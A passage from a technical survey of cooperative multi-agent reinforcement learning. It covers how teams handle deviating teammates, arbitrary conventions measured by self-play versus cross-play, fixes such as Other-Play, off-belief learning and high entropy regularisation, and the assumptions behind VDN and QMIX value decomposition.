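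Immunity is too strong a requirement for most teams. All members share one return, so a team is 1-immune only if no deviation by any one member lowers that return. Even the careful runner's team is not 1-immune, because a deviation lowers its return from 10 to 6. Only a team with a spare member could come close, such as the adapted squad on 4m_vs_3m that kept nearly its full reward under attack. Halpern notes that for any values other than $(1,0)$, a robust equilibrium does not exist in general.

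Eliaz's fault tolerance is a weaker requirement that fits the idea of avoidable loss better. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) describes it as requiring each working player's strategy to be a best response to whatever the faulty players do, provided the other working players follow their own strategies. The careful runner meets this requirement against any gatekeeper in the two-step game. In the earlier three-action game, no agent can meet it, because it must choose before seeing its partner's action.

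### Whether exploration supplies the missing situations

Agents sometimes depart from their best policy during training. Value-based methods usually make each agent pick a random action some fraction of the time, and policy gradient methods sample actions from a partly random policy. Partners therefore sometimes behave oddly, and the visitation weight of a shut gate is never quite zero while training continues.

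Suppose each agent acts at random on 5% of its steps, independently of the others. In a team of five, at least one agent acts at random on about 23% of steps, so its teammates get plenty of practice with isolated random actions. Long runs of random actions by one agent are much rarer. The table gives the chance that such a run begins at a given step, and the number of runs to expect in ten million steps of training with five agents.

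| Random actions in a row by one agent | Probability | Expected number in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2,500,000 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 125,000 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 6,250 |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 16 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹³ | 0.000005 |

A StarCraft unit or robot that breaks down can stay broken for much longer than ten steps. Random actions also tend to cancel out, whereas the hijacked Stalker in Lin and colleagues' experiment walked steadily away from its team. If each random draw has five equally likely options, the chance that ten draws in a row all go in one chosen direction is about $10^{-7}$.

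More exploration would produce longer runs of unusual actions, but the partners would explore more too. To learn how a competent squad should respond, the agents need to experience one of them acting unusually for ten steps in a row while the other four behave normally. At an exploration rate $r$, this has probability $r^{10}(1-r)^{40}$, which peaks at about $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$ when $r = 0.2$. Even at that rate, the expected number of such cases in ten million steps is below 0.001, and agents that act at random a fifth of the time would be learning to work with noisy partners. These figures are rough because a policy gradient agent's randomness isn't uniform, but no plausible adjustment would make such cases common enough to learn from.

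The short slips that do occur in training may even teach an agent the wrong response to a lasting deviation. When a partner slips for one step and then returns to its policy, the best response is usually to carry on as planned. Thousands of such episodes reward an agent for acting as if its partner will recover. An agent with memory could in principle learn to rely less on recovery the longer a deviation lasts, but only from long examples, which training almost never contains.

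### Erratic partners early in training

At the start of training, every policy is close to random, so partners deviate for whole episodes. The agents could learn to cope with a broken teammate during this period.

In the gate game, training partly teaches the runner what to do at a shut gate. Suppose both agents start at 50% and follow the exact gradient at the same learning rate, each adjusting a single softmax score. Solving the equations shows that by the time the gatekeeper fails only 1% of the time, the runner takes the long way at a shut gate 77% of the time. Reducing the gatekeeper's failures to one in a million takes about ten thousand times as many updates as reaching 1%, and raises the runner's figure only to 92%. The runner's response to a shut gate therefore roughly reflects what it had learned by the time the gatekeeper became reliable, rather than pure chance.

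The gate game is easy for the runner, who only has to choose the long way. If that route required ten correct moves in a row with five options each, a random runner would complete it about once in ten million attempts. It would almost never be rewarded for trying the route while the gatekeeper was unreliable, and by the time it could navigate, the gate would nearly always be open. In a more extreme example from Kakade and Langford, an agent acting at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps on average to reach the goal in a chain of 50 states where two of the three actions lead away from it.

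The other teammates also act erratically early in training, so they can't yet coordinate the joint response that a broken teammate may require. *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a constructed task in which the reward that matters lies in a state that all $n$ agents must reach. With a common form of independent random exploration, the probability of ever reaching that state is at most $0.45^n$, which is under 2% for five agents. The bound is specific to that task, but it illustrates how quickly joint discoveries can become unlikely as teams grow.

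Agents may also lose what they learned early in training. PPO-based methods discard episodes after using them for an update. Value-based methods keep a store of past episodes, and *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (2024) shows, using MADDPG, that the larger the store, the more its typical joint action differs from what the agents would do now. A very large store would keep episodes with erratic early partners for longer, but it would still lack the episodes that matter most, in which one agent fails and the others are already skilled.

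### What networks and entropy bonuses add

Off-path behaviour gets strictly no correction only in a tabular policy, which stores its action for each history separately. A neural network uses the same weights for every history, so each update on a visited history also shifts the agent's actions in histories it has never encountered. A trained team's off-path behaviour therefore extends what worked on path, and the result may be very good or very bad. A runner whose network has learned to head for the gate every time will probably do so even when the gate is shut. The eight Stalkers likewise kept attacking in a battle where attacking loses.

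Evidence from changing a team's opponents suggests that this extension is often unreliable. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained teams in SMAX against the default enemy and found that they did well in training but collapsed against unfamiliar enemy strategies. Performance remained vulnerable even when teams trained against several kinds of enemy and had a module for inferring which kind they faced. Because the change was in the opponents, the result shows only that these networks generalise poorly to new behaviour by other agents, and a new teammate could be easier or harder to handle.

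A limited network can also face a trade-off between ordinary play and unlikely situations. Kakade and Langford propose starting some episodes from a wider spread of states, which gives unlikely states more weight. If any policy is allowed, one policy is best from every starting state, so the wider spread need not worsen ordinary play. But they warn that within a restricted class of policies, the one that does best from the wider spread may do poorly from the normal start. A team that uses the same idea to practise with broken members might therefore do worse in ordinary play.

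An *entropy bonus* is a small reward for keeping the policy random, which many policy gradient methods use to stop agents from settling too early. It makes rare actions more likely, so agents train more on the states that follow a partner's slip. It doesn't make a partner's odd behaviour last, because the agent still draws each action separately, and the probability of a run of random actions falls quickly with its length. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) argues that agents need to experience a variety of partners during training to generalise well, and that training for maximum entropy probably wouldn't ever produce the unusual partner policies used in its experiments. A noisier version of the usual partner still has the same habits, and an agent can learn to depend on them just as closely.

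## How teammates settle into fixed conventions

Agents that train together come to depend on one another's habits, and many of those habits are arbitrary. Two cooks in a narrow kitchen can pass each other if both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. A *convention* is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if everyone uses it. Teams develop conventions through *co-adaptation*, in which agents learn at the same time and adapt to one another's habits.

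### Telling a convention from a skill

A skill is useful with any competent partner. For example, a marine that steps back out of a Zealot's reach after each shot takes less damage whatever the rest of the squad does. Concentrating fire takes skill too, but it also requires the squad to agree on a target. If four marines always shoot the leftmost enemy first and a fifth has learned to start from the right, the squad takes longer to kill its first enemy, even if all five shoot equally well.

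A single action can convey both information guaranteed by the rules and information that depends on a convention. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, give the example of a Hanabi player who points out a partner's green card. The rules guarantee that the card is green. If the players also have a convention of pointing out a colour only when the card is playable, the partner can infer that the card is playable, but this inference is only as reliable as the other player's commitment to the convention. Conventions can also build on each other. Once both players rely on this convention, leaving such a card unplayed can signal that something else is more urgent. A *grounded policy* avoids this dependence because its actions are based on what the agent observes, not on a prior arrangement with its partners.

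Researchers detect conventions by comparing *self-play*, where they test agents with the partners they trained with, and *cross-play*, where they test them with partners from separate training runs. The runs often differ only in the random seed, which determines the networks' starting weights and the random choices during training. For two-agent teams $\pi$ and $\rho$, the cross-play score is

$$XP(\pi, \rho) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_1, \rho_2) + J(\rho_1, \pi_2)\right].$$

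If two teams do well in self-play but badly in cross-play, they have probably learned incompatible conventions. A teammate that knew its partner's policy could then avoid nearly all of the lost return, because the partner already earns a high return with its own teammate and the best response to it earns at least that much.

### How a chance tilt becomes a habit

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, use the three-action game from earlier to illustrate incompatible conventions. The agents earn 2 if both play action 1 or both play action 2, −2 if one plays each, and 1 if either plays action 3. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that an agent's partner plays actions 1 and 2. The three actions then earn, on average,

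$$1 + p - 3q, \qquad 1 + q - 3p, \qquad 1.$$

Random starting weights are never perfectly balanced, so suppose both agents begin with $p = 0.35$ and $q = 0.32$. Action 1 earns 0.39, action 2 earns 0.27 and action 3 earns 1. Both agents shift towards action 3, but they give up action 2 faster than action 1 because it earns less. Each agent therefore soon has a partner with a clearer preference for action 1, which lowers the value of action 2 further. If the agents have identical policies and follow the exact softmax gradient, the balance between the two actions changes at the rate

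$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{q} = (p - q)\left(p + q + 6pq - p^2 - q^2\right).$$

The second bracket is always positive, so whichever of actions 1 and 2 starts ahead keeps growing relative to the other. Once $p$ is more than three times $q$, action 1 earns more than the safe action, which gives the agents a reason to return to it. Playing it more often raises its expected reward further, until both agents play it every time and earn 2. If $q$ had started slightly ahead, the same process would have ended with action 2. The process can be slow, because the agents rarely play actions 1 and 2 while action 3, the safe action, is ahead. A run that stops early may leave them on the safe action.

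This feedback occurs only when both agents are learning. If one agent kept its starting probabilities, the other would compare 0.39, 0.27 and 1 and settle on action 3. When both learn, an accidental difference of three percentage points can permanently determine what they do. Neither agent can gain by changing alone afterwards.

Across many runs, about half the teams should settle on each convention. Every team scores 2 in self-play, but two agents with opposite conventions score −2 together, so random pairs from a large population average 0. Always playing action 3 would average 1, but training to maximise self-play return favours the conventions because they score 2.

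In games with hidden information, the same feedback can give meaning to a signal that starts with none. Hu and colleagues tested this with two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees a pet, which is a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or leave it off, which doesn't affect the reward, remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, which lowers the reward by 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. If the game continues, Bob guesses the pet, for a gain or loss of 10, or declines for 0.5. If Alice happens to switch the light on slightly more often for cats, Bob does better to guess "cat" than "dog" when it is on, and his guesses then reward Alice for using the light more consistently. In ten self-play runs the agents learned to use the light, but when Hu and colleagues paired agents from different runs, about half the pairs gained 10 and the rest lost 10.

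### Agents that do well without observing anything

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, tested how much trained agents rely on such conventions. In their Prediction Game, four agents each choose an action at every step and also predict the actions of the other three. Each agent observes only what its two neighbours did on the previous step. The team shares a reward that depends on how accurate the predictions are, so an agent apparently needs to model its teammates to do well.

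The agents trained with IPPO, without sharing weights, for ten million steps and with ten random seeds. Some had recurrent networks, which have memory, and others had feed-forward networks, which react only to the current input. Tessera and colleagues also trained "blind" versions of both, which received no observations, not even of their own past actions. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with agents whose policies stayed fixed.

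| Agents | Score with training partners | Score after replacing two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Feed-forward, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well as the others in training because a teammate that always does the same thing is easy to predict. A blind feed-forward agent gets the same empty input at every step, so it can have only one fixed set of action probabilities. A team of them could score 9.23 only because each agent had become almost perfectly predictable to the rest. The agents that could observe their neighbours had learned similar habits, and Tessera and colleagues found that these agents' actions carried little information about their observations or memory.

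When two partners changed, the recurrent agents scored about the same as the blind ones, and the feed-forward agents that could observe their neighbours had the lowest average. The ability to observe partners did not clearly help agents that had never needed it.

The replacement partners could be predicted. Each repeated an action for a fixed number of steps before the next, for example 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, and began each episode at a random point in its cycle. In a second experiment, Tessera and colleagues trained new agents beside two of these partners from the start. The new agents could not co-adapt with the partners, which never changed in response, or memorise a schedule, since the starting point varied. The recurrent agents learned to work out where each partner was in its cycle. The feed-forward agents did worse, and the blind agents failed to predict these partners. This time the agents'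 actions depended much more on their observations and memory, so they had learned grounded policies with the same networks and algorithm.

At least part of the fall from 9.97 to 4.80 was therefore avoidable. Tessera and colleagues do not say how much, and some of it was certainly unavoidable, since even a perfect reasoner has only a one in four chance of guessing a cycling partner's first action. They also replaced half the team, a larger change than one deviating member. Still, the agents kept relying on their old habits when observing their partners would have helped.

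Tessera and colleagues blame the design of the tasks more than the algorithms. In their view, a task that agents can solve with an arbitrary shared habit doesn't test whether they can reason about others. They found a milder version of the problem in MaBrax, a set of simulated robots whose body parts are controlled by separate agents. Blind agents, which had no information about their own joints or the other agents, still earned substantial returns on several of the robots. The experiments used only independent learners, so they don't show whether a centralised critic or shared weights would change the result.

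### Coupled actions in the standard tasks

In their 2026 audit of 37 scenarios, Tessera and colleagues looked for signs of conventions with a measure they call action-action coupling. For agents $i$ and $j$, it is the conditional mutual information

$$I(A^i_t; A^j_t \mid O^i_t, O^j_t),$$

which is how much one agent's action reveals about the other's action at the same step, beyond what their current observations already explain. Suppose two agents in Simple Spread always go to different landmarks when either could take either one. Knowing where one is going then tells an observer where the other is going, even if nothing in their current observations settles the matter.

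Tessera and colleagues found this coupling in 24 of the 37 scenarios (64.9%), including all five layouts of the original Overcooked. One cook's past behaviour also helped to predict the other's next action in only two of those five layouts. They interpret this combination as a sign of rigid habits about position. In Overcooked V2, which hides some information, past behaviour helped with prediction in all 11 layouts, and same-moment coupling appeared in nine.

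The test has a low bar. Tessera and colleagues set a baseline by measuring the coupling again after shuffling each agent's actions within an episode, which breaks any link between agents. A scenario counted if any agent's coupling exceeded the baseline average under any of the algorithms and network types they tried. The measure also does not separate a sensible division of labour from an arbitrary convention. Two cooks may have coupled actions because one is closer to the pot, or because they happened to settle on which of them fetches onions.

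A measure of same-moment coupling can also miss conventions. The audit found no such coupling in Hanabi, where cross-play scores provide some of the clearest evidence of conventions. Hanabi players take turns, so a hint and the response to it fall on different steps. The measure of influence over time did detect a dependence in Hanabi.

Tessera and colleagues caution that their probes do not directly measure generalisation, so the 64.9% figure is not an estimate of how many teams would fail with a new partner. Relying on conventions can make a team fragile to a changed teammate, but they note that it may also help the team cope with noisy sensors, because its agents pay less attention to their observations. When they added noise to the observations in two particle tasks, the agents in Simple Spread, whose actions depended more on their observations, lost more return than those in Simple Reference.

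### Training for partners from other runs

Most later work on the problem builds on two algorithms, from 2020 and 2021, designed to prevent arbitrary conventions. They are meant to achieve *zero-shot coordination*, in which agents from separate training runs work together well the first time they meet.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) note in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that many conventions come from symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping actions 1 and 2 in the three-action game. Their method, Other-Play, trains each agent with a partner whose labels are shuffled at random according to these symmetries. If an agent always plays action 1, its partner plays action 1 half the time and action 2 the other half, so the average payoff is 0. Action 3 still has a payoff of 1, so training favours it.

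"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination illustrates fixed conventions with a game in which two players choose among ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Teams trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, and then usually fail with a partner from another training run. Teams trained with Other-Play choose the tenth, because it is the only lever that players can single out without first agreeing on labels.

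In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them during training. SAD, a strong self-play method, scored 23.97 out of 25 with its training partners but only 2.52 in cross-play, where agents from separate training runs are paired. With Other-Play and an extra training task, in which agents predict whether a card is playable, it scored 24.06 and 22.07. The extra task alone raised the cross-play score to 17.65, so Other-Play accounts for only part of the improvement. In a test with 20 human players, the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points and a self-play agent 9.15.

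The benefit of Other-Play varies between implementations. Twelve Other-Play agents in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) averaged 23.1 in self-play but 16.88 in cross-play. Other-Play also requires the symmetries to be known in advance, and it leaves in place conventions that don't depend on them. One Other-Play agent in Hanabi used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play its fifth card. Shuffling the colours can't disrupt this rule because the rule treats all colours alike.

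Off-belief learning, a 2021 method from Hu and colleagues, removes conventions by changing how agents interpret past actions. At each step, an agent chooses the action that would be best if everyone had acted at random until then and would play well from then on. A random player is as likely to give a hint when a card is playable as when it isn't, so the agent learns nothing from a hint beyond its literal content. It can still give useful hints, because it expects its partner to use the literal information well.

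In the game with the cat and the dog, off-belief learning leads Alice to remove the barrier, which earns 5 in both self-play and cross-play. In Hanabi, it scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play with almost no conventions. Hu and colleagues then added shared conventions in a controlled order by repeating the training, with agents assuming that past actions came from the previous level's policy rather than from a random player. By the fourth level, the scores rose to 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play.

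Off-belief learning guarantees a unique policy only when players take turns. In a single simultaneous move there are no past actions to reinterpret, so the method is the same as self-play and could settle on either convention in the three-action game. Hu and colleagues suggest treating the moves as if one player went first and the other couldn't see that move. The second player would then assume the first move was random and play the safe action.

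### Keeping the agents random for longer

Forkel and colleagues found that a much simpler change, raising the *entropy coefficient* $\alpha$ (the weight of the entropy bonus), can prevent incompatible conventions. They proved that in any Dec-POMDP with finitely many states, actions and steps, all training runs reach the same joint policy if $\alpha$ is above some threshold, whatever their starting point. That joint policy also treats symmetrical options alike, so a team's cross-play return equals its self-play return.

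In the three-action game, action 1 overtakes the safe action only if the partner plays action 1 more than three times as often as action 2. A strong entropy bonus keeps the partner playing both actions too evenly for that to happen. In the experiments by Forkel and colleagues, the agents stopped settling on conventions somewhere between $\alpha = 1.0$ and $\alpha = 1.2$. The trained policies were still quite random, so after training each agent switched to always taking its most probable action, which here is action 3.

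The proof assumes that policies are tables rather than neural networks and that learning follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version also covered noisy gradients with steps of ordinary size. Forkel and colleagues withdrew that part after finding a mistake in the proof, but they still expect the result to be true.

The theorem also depends on PPO's bonus rewarding randomness only at the current step. Some other methods push agents towards situations where they could be more random later. To show the difference, Forkel and colleagues add a second round to the three-action game. Agents reach it only by earning 2 in the first round, and there they choose among ten actions that do nothing. A method that rewards future randomness gives the agents an extra reason to agree on action 1 or action 2, and raising $\alpha$ strengthens that reason.

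Their main experiment used plain IPPO in Hanabi. Cross-play here fills each seat with an agent from a different run.

| Players | Self-play, low $\alpha$ | Cross-play, low $\alpha$ | Self-play, high $\alpha$ | Cross-play, high $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

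The low coefficient was 0.01, and the high one was 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five. With two players, plain IPPO at 0.05 beat the previous best cross-play score of 24.30, which came from a specialised algorithm. These averages come from only four or five training runs per setting, but the differences at the low coefficient are too large for that to matter much. Agents with an almost perfect self-play score of 24.59 could score close to zero in cross-play, and changing only the coefficient removed nearly all of the gap.

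Agents without memory needed much higher coefficients before their runs became compatible. Forkel and colleagues suggest that because these agents can't remember earlier hints, they have to convey more with the latest one, and so rely on more specialised conventions.

The approach fails in Yokai, a cooperative card game recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi for testing coordination, where the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when $\alpha$ was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well. A version of the cat and dog game suggests why. Forkel and colleagues set the penalty for removing the barrier to either 3 or 8, and Alice can still end the game for a reward of 1. If Bob always guesses, removing the barrier is worthwhile only when he is right more than 70% of the time with a penalty of 3, or more than 95% of the time with a penalty of 8. A large entropy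 bonus keeps Bob from becoming that reliable, so Alice learns to end the game, even though removing the barrier at a penalty of 8 would earn 2 if Bob always guessed correctly. Some good ways of cooperating need a partner that almost never acts randomly, and agents can't discover them while training forces both to act randomly.

### A partner with no convention at all

Compatibility between training runs would help most when the deviating teammate is competent and comes from a similar training process. The evidence that it helps with other teammates is much weaker. In the Other-Play paper, Hu and colleagues state that their agents need to coordinate only with others optimised for the same purpose, not with arbitrary teams.

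In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of partners on Yokai. They varied the network design and other details of Other-Play across 22 implementations and kept the 11 that played well enough in self-play. Agents from different implementations scored 4.85 together on average, compared with 4.89 for agents from separate runs of one implementation. Small differences in code barely affected the score, but every partner had still trained with Other-Play on top of IPPO.

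In their 2021 off-belief experiments, Hu and colleagues tested two unfamiliar Hanabi partners. Color Bot trained with Other-Play, but an extra reward early in training led it to signal with colours, whereas ordinary Other-Play agents signal with numbers. Clone Bot learned to imitate human games.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
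| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The Other-Play agents scored 21.77 in cross-play partly because their training runs tended towards the same habit of signalling with numbers. Swapping colours for numbers is not a symmetry of Hanabi, so Other-Play doesn't train agents to handle a partner that signals with colours. Off-belief agents did much better with both bots. However, all of these partners were trying to play well and had consistent habits, so the tests didn't cover broken, random or hostile teammates.

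Forkel and colleagues' near-perfect Hanabi teams probably share this limitation. Grounded agents reach about 21 points, so a team that scores 24.45 almost certainly reads more into its partners' actions than their literal content. Different training runs are compatible because they agree on what the actions mean. If a malfunctioning partner gave hints at random, the agents would still read them as the usual signals and could play unplayable cards.

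In small games, compatibility between training runs can conflict with robustness to a deviating partner. In the original three-action game, the policy that makes all runs compatible is also the safe one. Forkel and colleagues describe another game, in which two agents earn 3 if both play action 1 or both play action 2, 2 if both play action 3, and nothing otherwise. The best policy that treats actions 1 and 2 alike is to play action 3, which earns 2 with every partner trained to do the same. With a partner that acts at random, it earns only 2/3 on average, while always playing action 1 would earn 1.

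An agent with a grounded policy reads nothing into its partner's past actions, so it cannot misinterpret a random one. But it can still depend on what the partner does next. In Hu and colleagues' version of the cat and dog game, a grounded Alice gives up 5 points to show Bob the pet, expecting him to guess correctly. If Bob instead picks at random among "cat", "dog" and declining, the team averages about −4.8 points, when Alice could have ended the game with a reward of 1 point.

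Alice can't find out about Bob before she pays. In longer games, an agent could observe its partner and adjust, as the recurrent agents in the Prediction Game did once training required it. Hu and colleagues note that people often adapt to each other and even introduce new conventions during a game, an ability that off-belief learning doesn't capture.

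## What value decomposition assumes about teammates

Agents can develop fixed conventions under almost any algorithm that trains them together. Value decomposition methods, such as VDN and QMIX, may add another weakness because they split the team's value between agents in a way that relies on assumptions about what the other agents will do.

### From a team value to separate values

A single team reward does not reveal which agent earned it. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), which introduced VDN, found that agents learning separately from the team reward did poorly, and so did one central learner controlling everybody. VDN is a compromise. Each agent $i$ has a network that gives a value $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ to each of its actions after its local history, and training adjusts all the networks together so that their sum fits the team's return:

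$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i).$$

Because each term of the sum depends on one agent's action only, agents that each pick their own highest-valued action also maximise the sum. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, gave the general requirement a name, *individual-global-max* (IGM):

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \left(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1), \dots, \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n)\right).$$

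QMIX satisfies IGM with something looser than a sum. A *mixing network* takes in all the agents' values and outputs the team value. Its weights come from further networks that read the true state, so one marine's value can count for more in some situations than in others. The weights can never be negative, which makes the mixing *monotonic*, meaning that the team value never falls when one agent's value rises:

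$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

QMIX's extra freedom matters in ordinary play. In *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) built a two-step game in which the first agent chooses between two versions of the second round. One always gives a reward of 7. The other gives 8 if both agents play action B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. VDN's sum could not fit the second option's rewards and put its best outcome at 6.51, so the team took the guaranteed 7. QMIX fitted the rewards exactly, and its team earned 8.

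The mixing network is used only during training. Afterwards, each agent keeps its own $Q_i$, which is used to rank that agent's actions and, as Rashid and colleagues point out, is not strictly an estimate of the team's return. An agent whose squad is collapsing therefore has no forecast of the team's return that could reflect the collapse.

### Good behaviour in the training target

VDN and QMIX learn by comparing the team value with a target built from the next step. If the team took joint action $\mathbf{a}$, received reward $r$ and reached histories $\mathbf{h}'$ and state $s'$, the target is

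$$y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{a}', s').$$

IGM makes the maximum in the target easy to compute, because the algorithm can find each agent's best action separately. The maximum covers every agent's next action, so the target gives each situation the value it would have if the whole team acted as well as possible from then on. This holds even when the recorded joint action $\mathbf{a}$ includes a mistake.

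A runner at a shut gate can go the long way for a reward of 6 or wait for a second attempt, which gives 9 if the gatekeeper opens and 0 if not. If the gatekeeper opened on only one in a hundred second attempts in the stored episodes, the average reward for waiting was 0.09. The training target for waiting is still 9 (without discounting), because it takes the maximum over the gatekeeper's next actions, however rarely the gatekeeper chose the best one. A runner trained this way therefore waits instead of going the long way.

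If the gatekeeper instead pulled the lever and the mechanism jammed, the episode would contain the right action followed by no reward, and the value of waiting would drop. So the target reflects equipment failures, but not a teammate that keeps choosing badly.

Independent Q-learning does not have this problem. Its target maximises only over the agent's own next action, and its partners' behaviour affects the target through the observations and rewards that followed. In the gate example, an independent runner would learn that waiting earns 0.09 and would take the long way. So the centralised part of training does make a difference here. This is a deduction from the two update rules, however, and Rashid and colleagues' StarCraft comparisons of the two methods measured only ordinary play.

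Lin and colleagues raised the same problem when planning an attack that would take control of a Stalker. They wrote that joint value networks are trained on the assumption that agents always choose optimally, so the networks predict the team's reward inaccurately when an agent misbehaves. They gave this as a reason for designing their attack differently, but did not measure the size of the error.

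### One ranking, whatever the teammates do

Monotonic mixing has a further consequence, which takes two lines to prove. Let $a_i^*$ be the action with agent $i$'s highest value after its history, and let the other agents do anything at all, $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$. Then for every other action $a_i$,

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i^*) \ge Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$
$$\Rightarrow \quad Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, a_i^*, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) \ge Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}),$$

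because $Q_{tot}$ never falls when $Q_i$ rises and nothing else has changed. Under a monotonic team value, an agent's best action is therefore the same whatever its teammates are doing at that moment.

In some tasks, an agent's best action does not depend on what its teammates do, as monotonic value decomposition assumes. In the second round of the two-step game, action B is at least as good as action A whichever action the partner picks. If the partner plays A by mistake, the team earns 1 instead of 8, and the other agent could not have reduced the loss by acting differently. Where the monotonic assumption is correct, an agent that follows its values is making the best response to any mistake its partner makes at that moment.

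Among their simpler attacks, Lin and colleagues had the Stalker take either the action its own network rated worst or the action that gave the lowest output from the mixing network. The same inequality makes these identical for a monotonic mixer, apart from ties. The optimised policy did more harm, so the team value was a mediocre guide to how a member could do the most damage.

### A game where the best pair gets the lowest value

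Monotonic values go wrong when an agent's best action does depend on what the others do at the same moment. Son and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step game for two agents with three actions each:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & -12 & -12 \\ -12 & 0 & 0 \\ -12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The team receives its highest payoff, 8, when both agents play action 1. It receives −12 if only one agent plays action 1 and 0 if neither does.

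Suppose the training data contain all nine pairs equally often. The sum with the smallest squared error gives each pair its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. The first row averages $-16/3$, the other two average $-4$, and the whole table averages $-40/9$. The best pair therefore gets $-16/3 - 16/3 + 40/9 \approx -6.2$, and each pair worth 0 gets $-4 - 4 + 40/9 \approx -3.6$. Son and colleagues trained networks on the game for 20,000 steps with fully random actions, and the results were close to the exact sum.

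| Pair | True payoff | Best-fitting sum | Trained VDN | Trained QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play action 1 | 8 | −6.2 | −5.42 | −8.08 |
| Only one plays action 1 | −12 | −4.9 | −4.70 to −3.87 | −8.08 |
| Neither plays action 1 | 0 | −3.6 | −3.63 to −3.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |

VDN assigns its lowest value to the best pair of actions. Each agent separately prefers action 2 or 3, so the team earns 0 instead of 8.

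QMIX makes the same choice with different numbers. Its −8.08 is almost exactly the average of the five payoffs that involve action 1, the 8 and four −12s. In their Weighted QMIX paper, Rashid and colleagues use this game to argue that even a perfect monotonic fit picks the wrong pair, and they put its value for the best pair at −12. But theirs is not the best fit. Its total squared error is 400, while the trained network's solution has about 320. A monotonic function worth 8 at the best pair and −6 everywhere else has an error of only 288, and it picks the right pair. So monotonicity did not force the wrong answer that training reached on this game. Their general claim does hold if the game has a fourth action that pays the same as actions 2 and 3. The best fit that ranks the right pair first then has an error of 518, while a fit that ranks it last has 343.

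### When the partner leaves the best pair

Now suppose a team does coordinate on action 1 and earns 8. If one agent starts to leave action 1 on a share $p$ of the rounds, playing 2 or 3 instead, its teammate earns on average

$$8(1-p) - 12p = 8 - 20p \quad \text{from action 1}, \qquad -12(1-p) = -12 + 12p \quad \text{from action 2 or 3}.$$

The two expected payoffs are equal at $p = 20/32 = 0.625$, so action 1 stops being the best reply once the partner plays another action more than 62.5% of the time.

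| Share of rounds the partner leaves action 1 | Return if the teammate stays on action 1 | Best achievable return | Unavoidable loss | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 50% | −2 | −2 | 10 | 0 |
| 62.5% | −4.5 | −4.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 75% | −7 | −3 | 11 | 4 |
| 100% | −12 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

As in the three-action game, the avoidable loss begins only past the threshold. Here, the avoidable loss is larger than the unavoidable loss when the partner has left permanently.

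The teammate's learned values do not follow this change. If two agents in the training data each played action 1 with probability $c$, independently, then the best-fitting sum puts action 1 above the other two by

$$\left[8c - 12(1-c)\right] - \left[-12c\right] = 32c - 12.$$

This is positive when $c$ is above 37.5%, the same threshold as before. VDN therefore ranks highest the action that is the best response to the average partner in its data. In uniform data, $c$ is one third, just below the threshold, which is why VDN failed on the game. If a team already favours action 1 and explores on 5% of its steps, $c \approx 0.967$ and the gap is about 18.9 in favour of action 1. VDN's estimate stays at 18.9 after training ends, whatever the partner does, although the true gap is −12 if the partner never plays action 1.

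### What no decentralised agent could do

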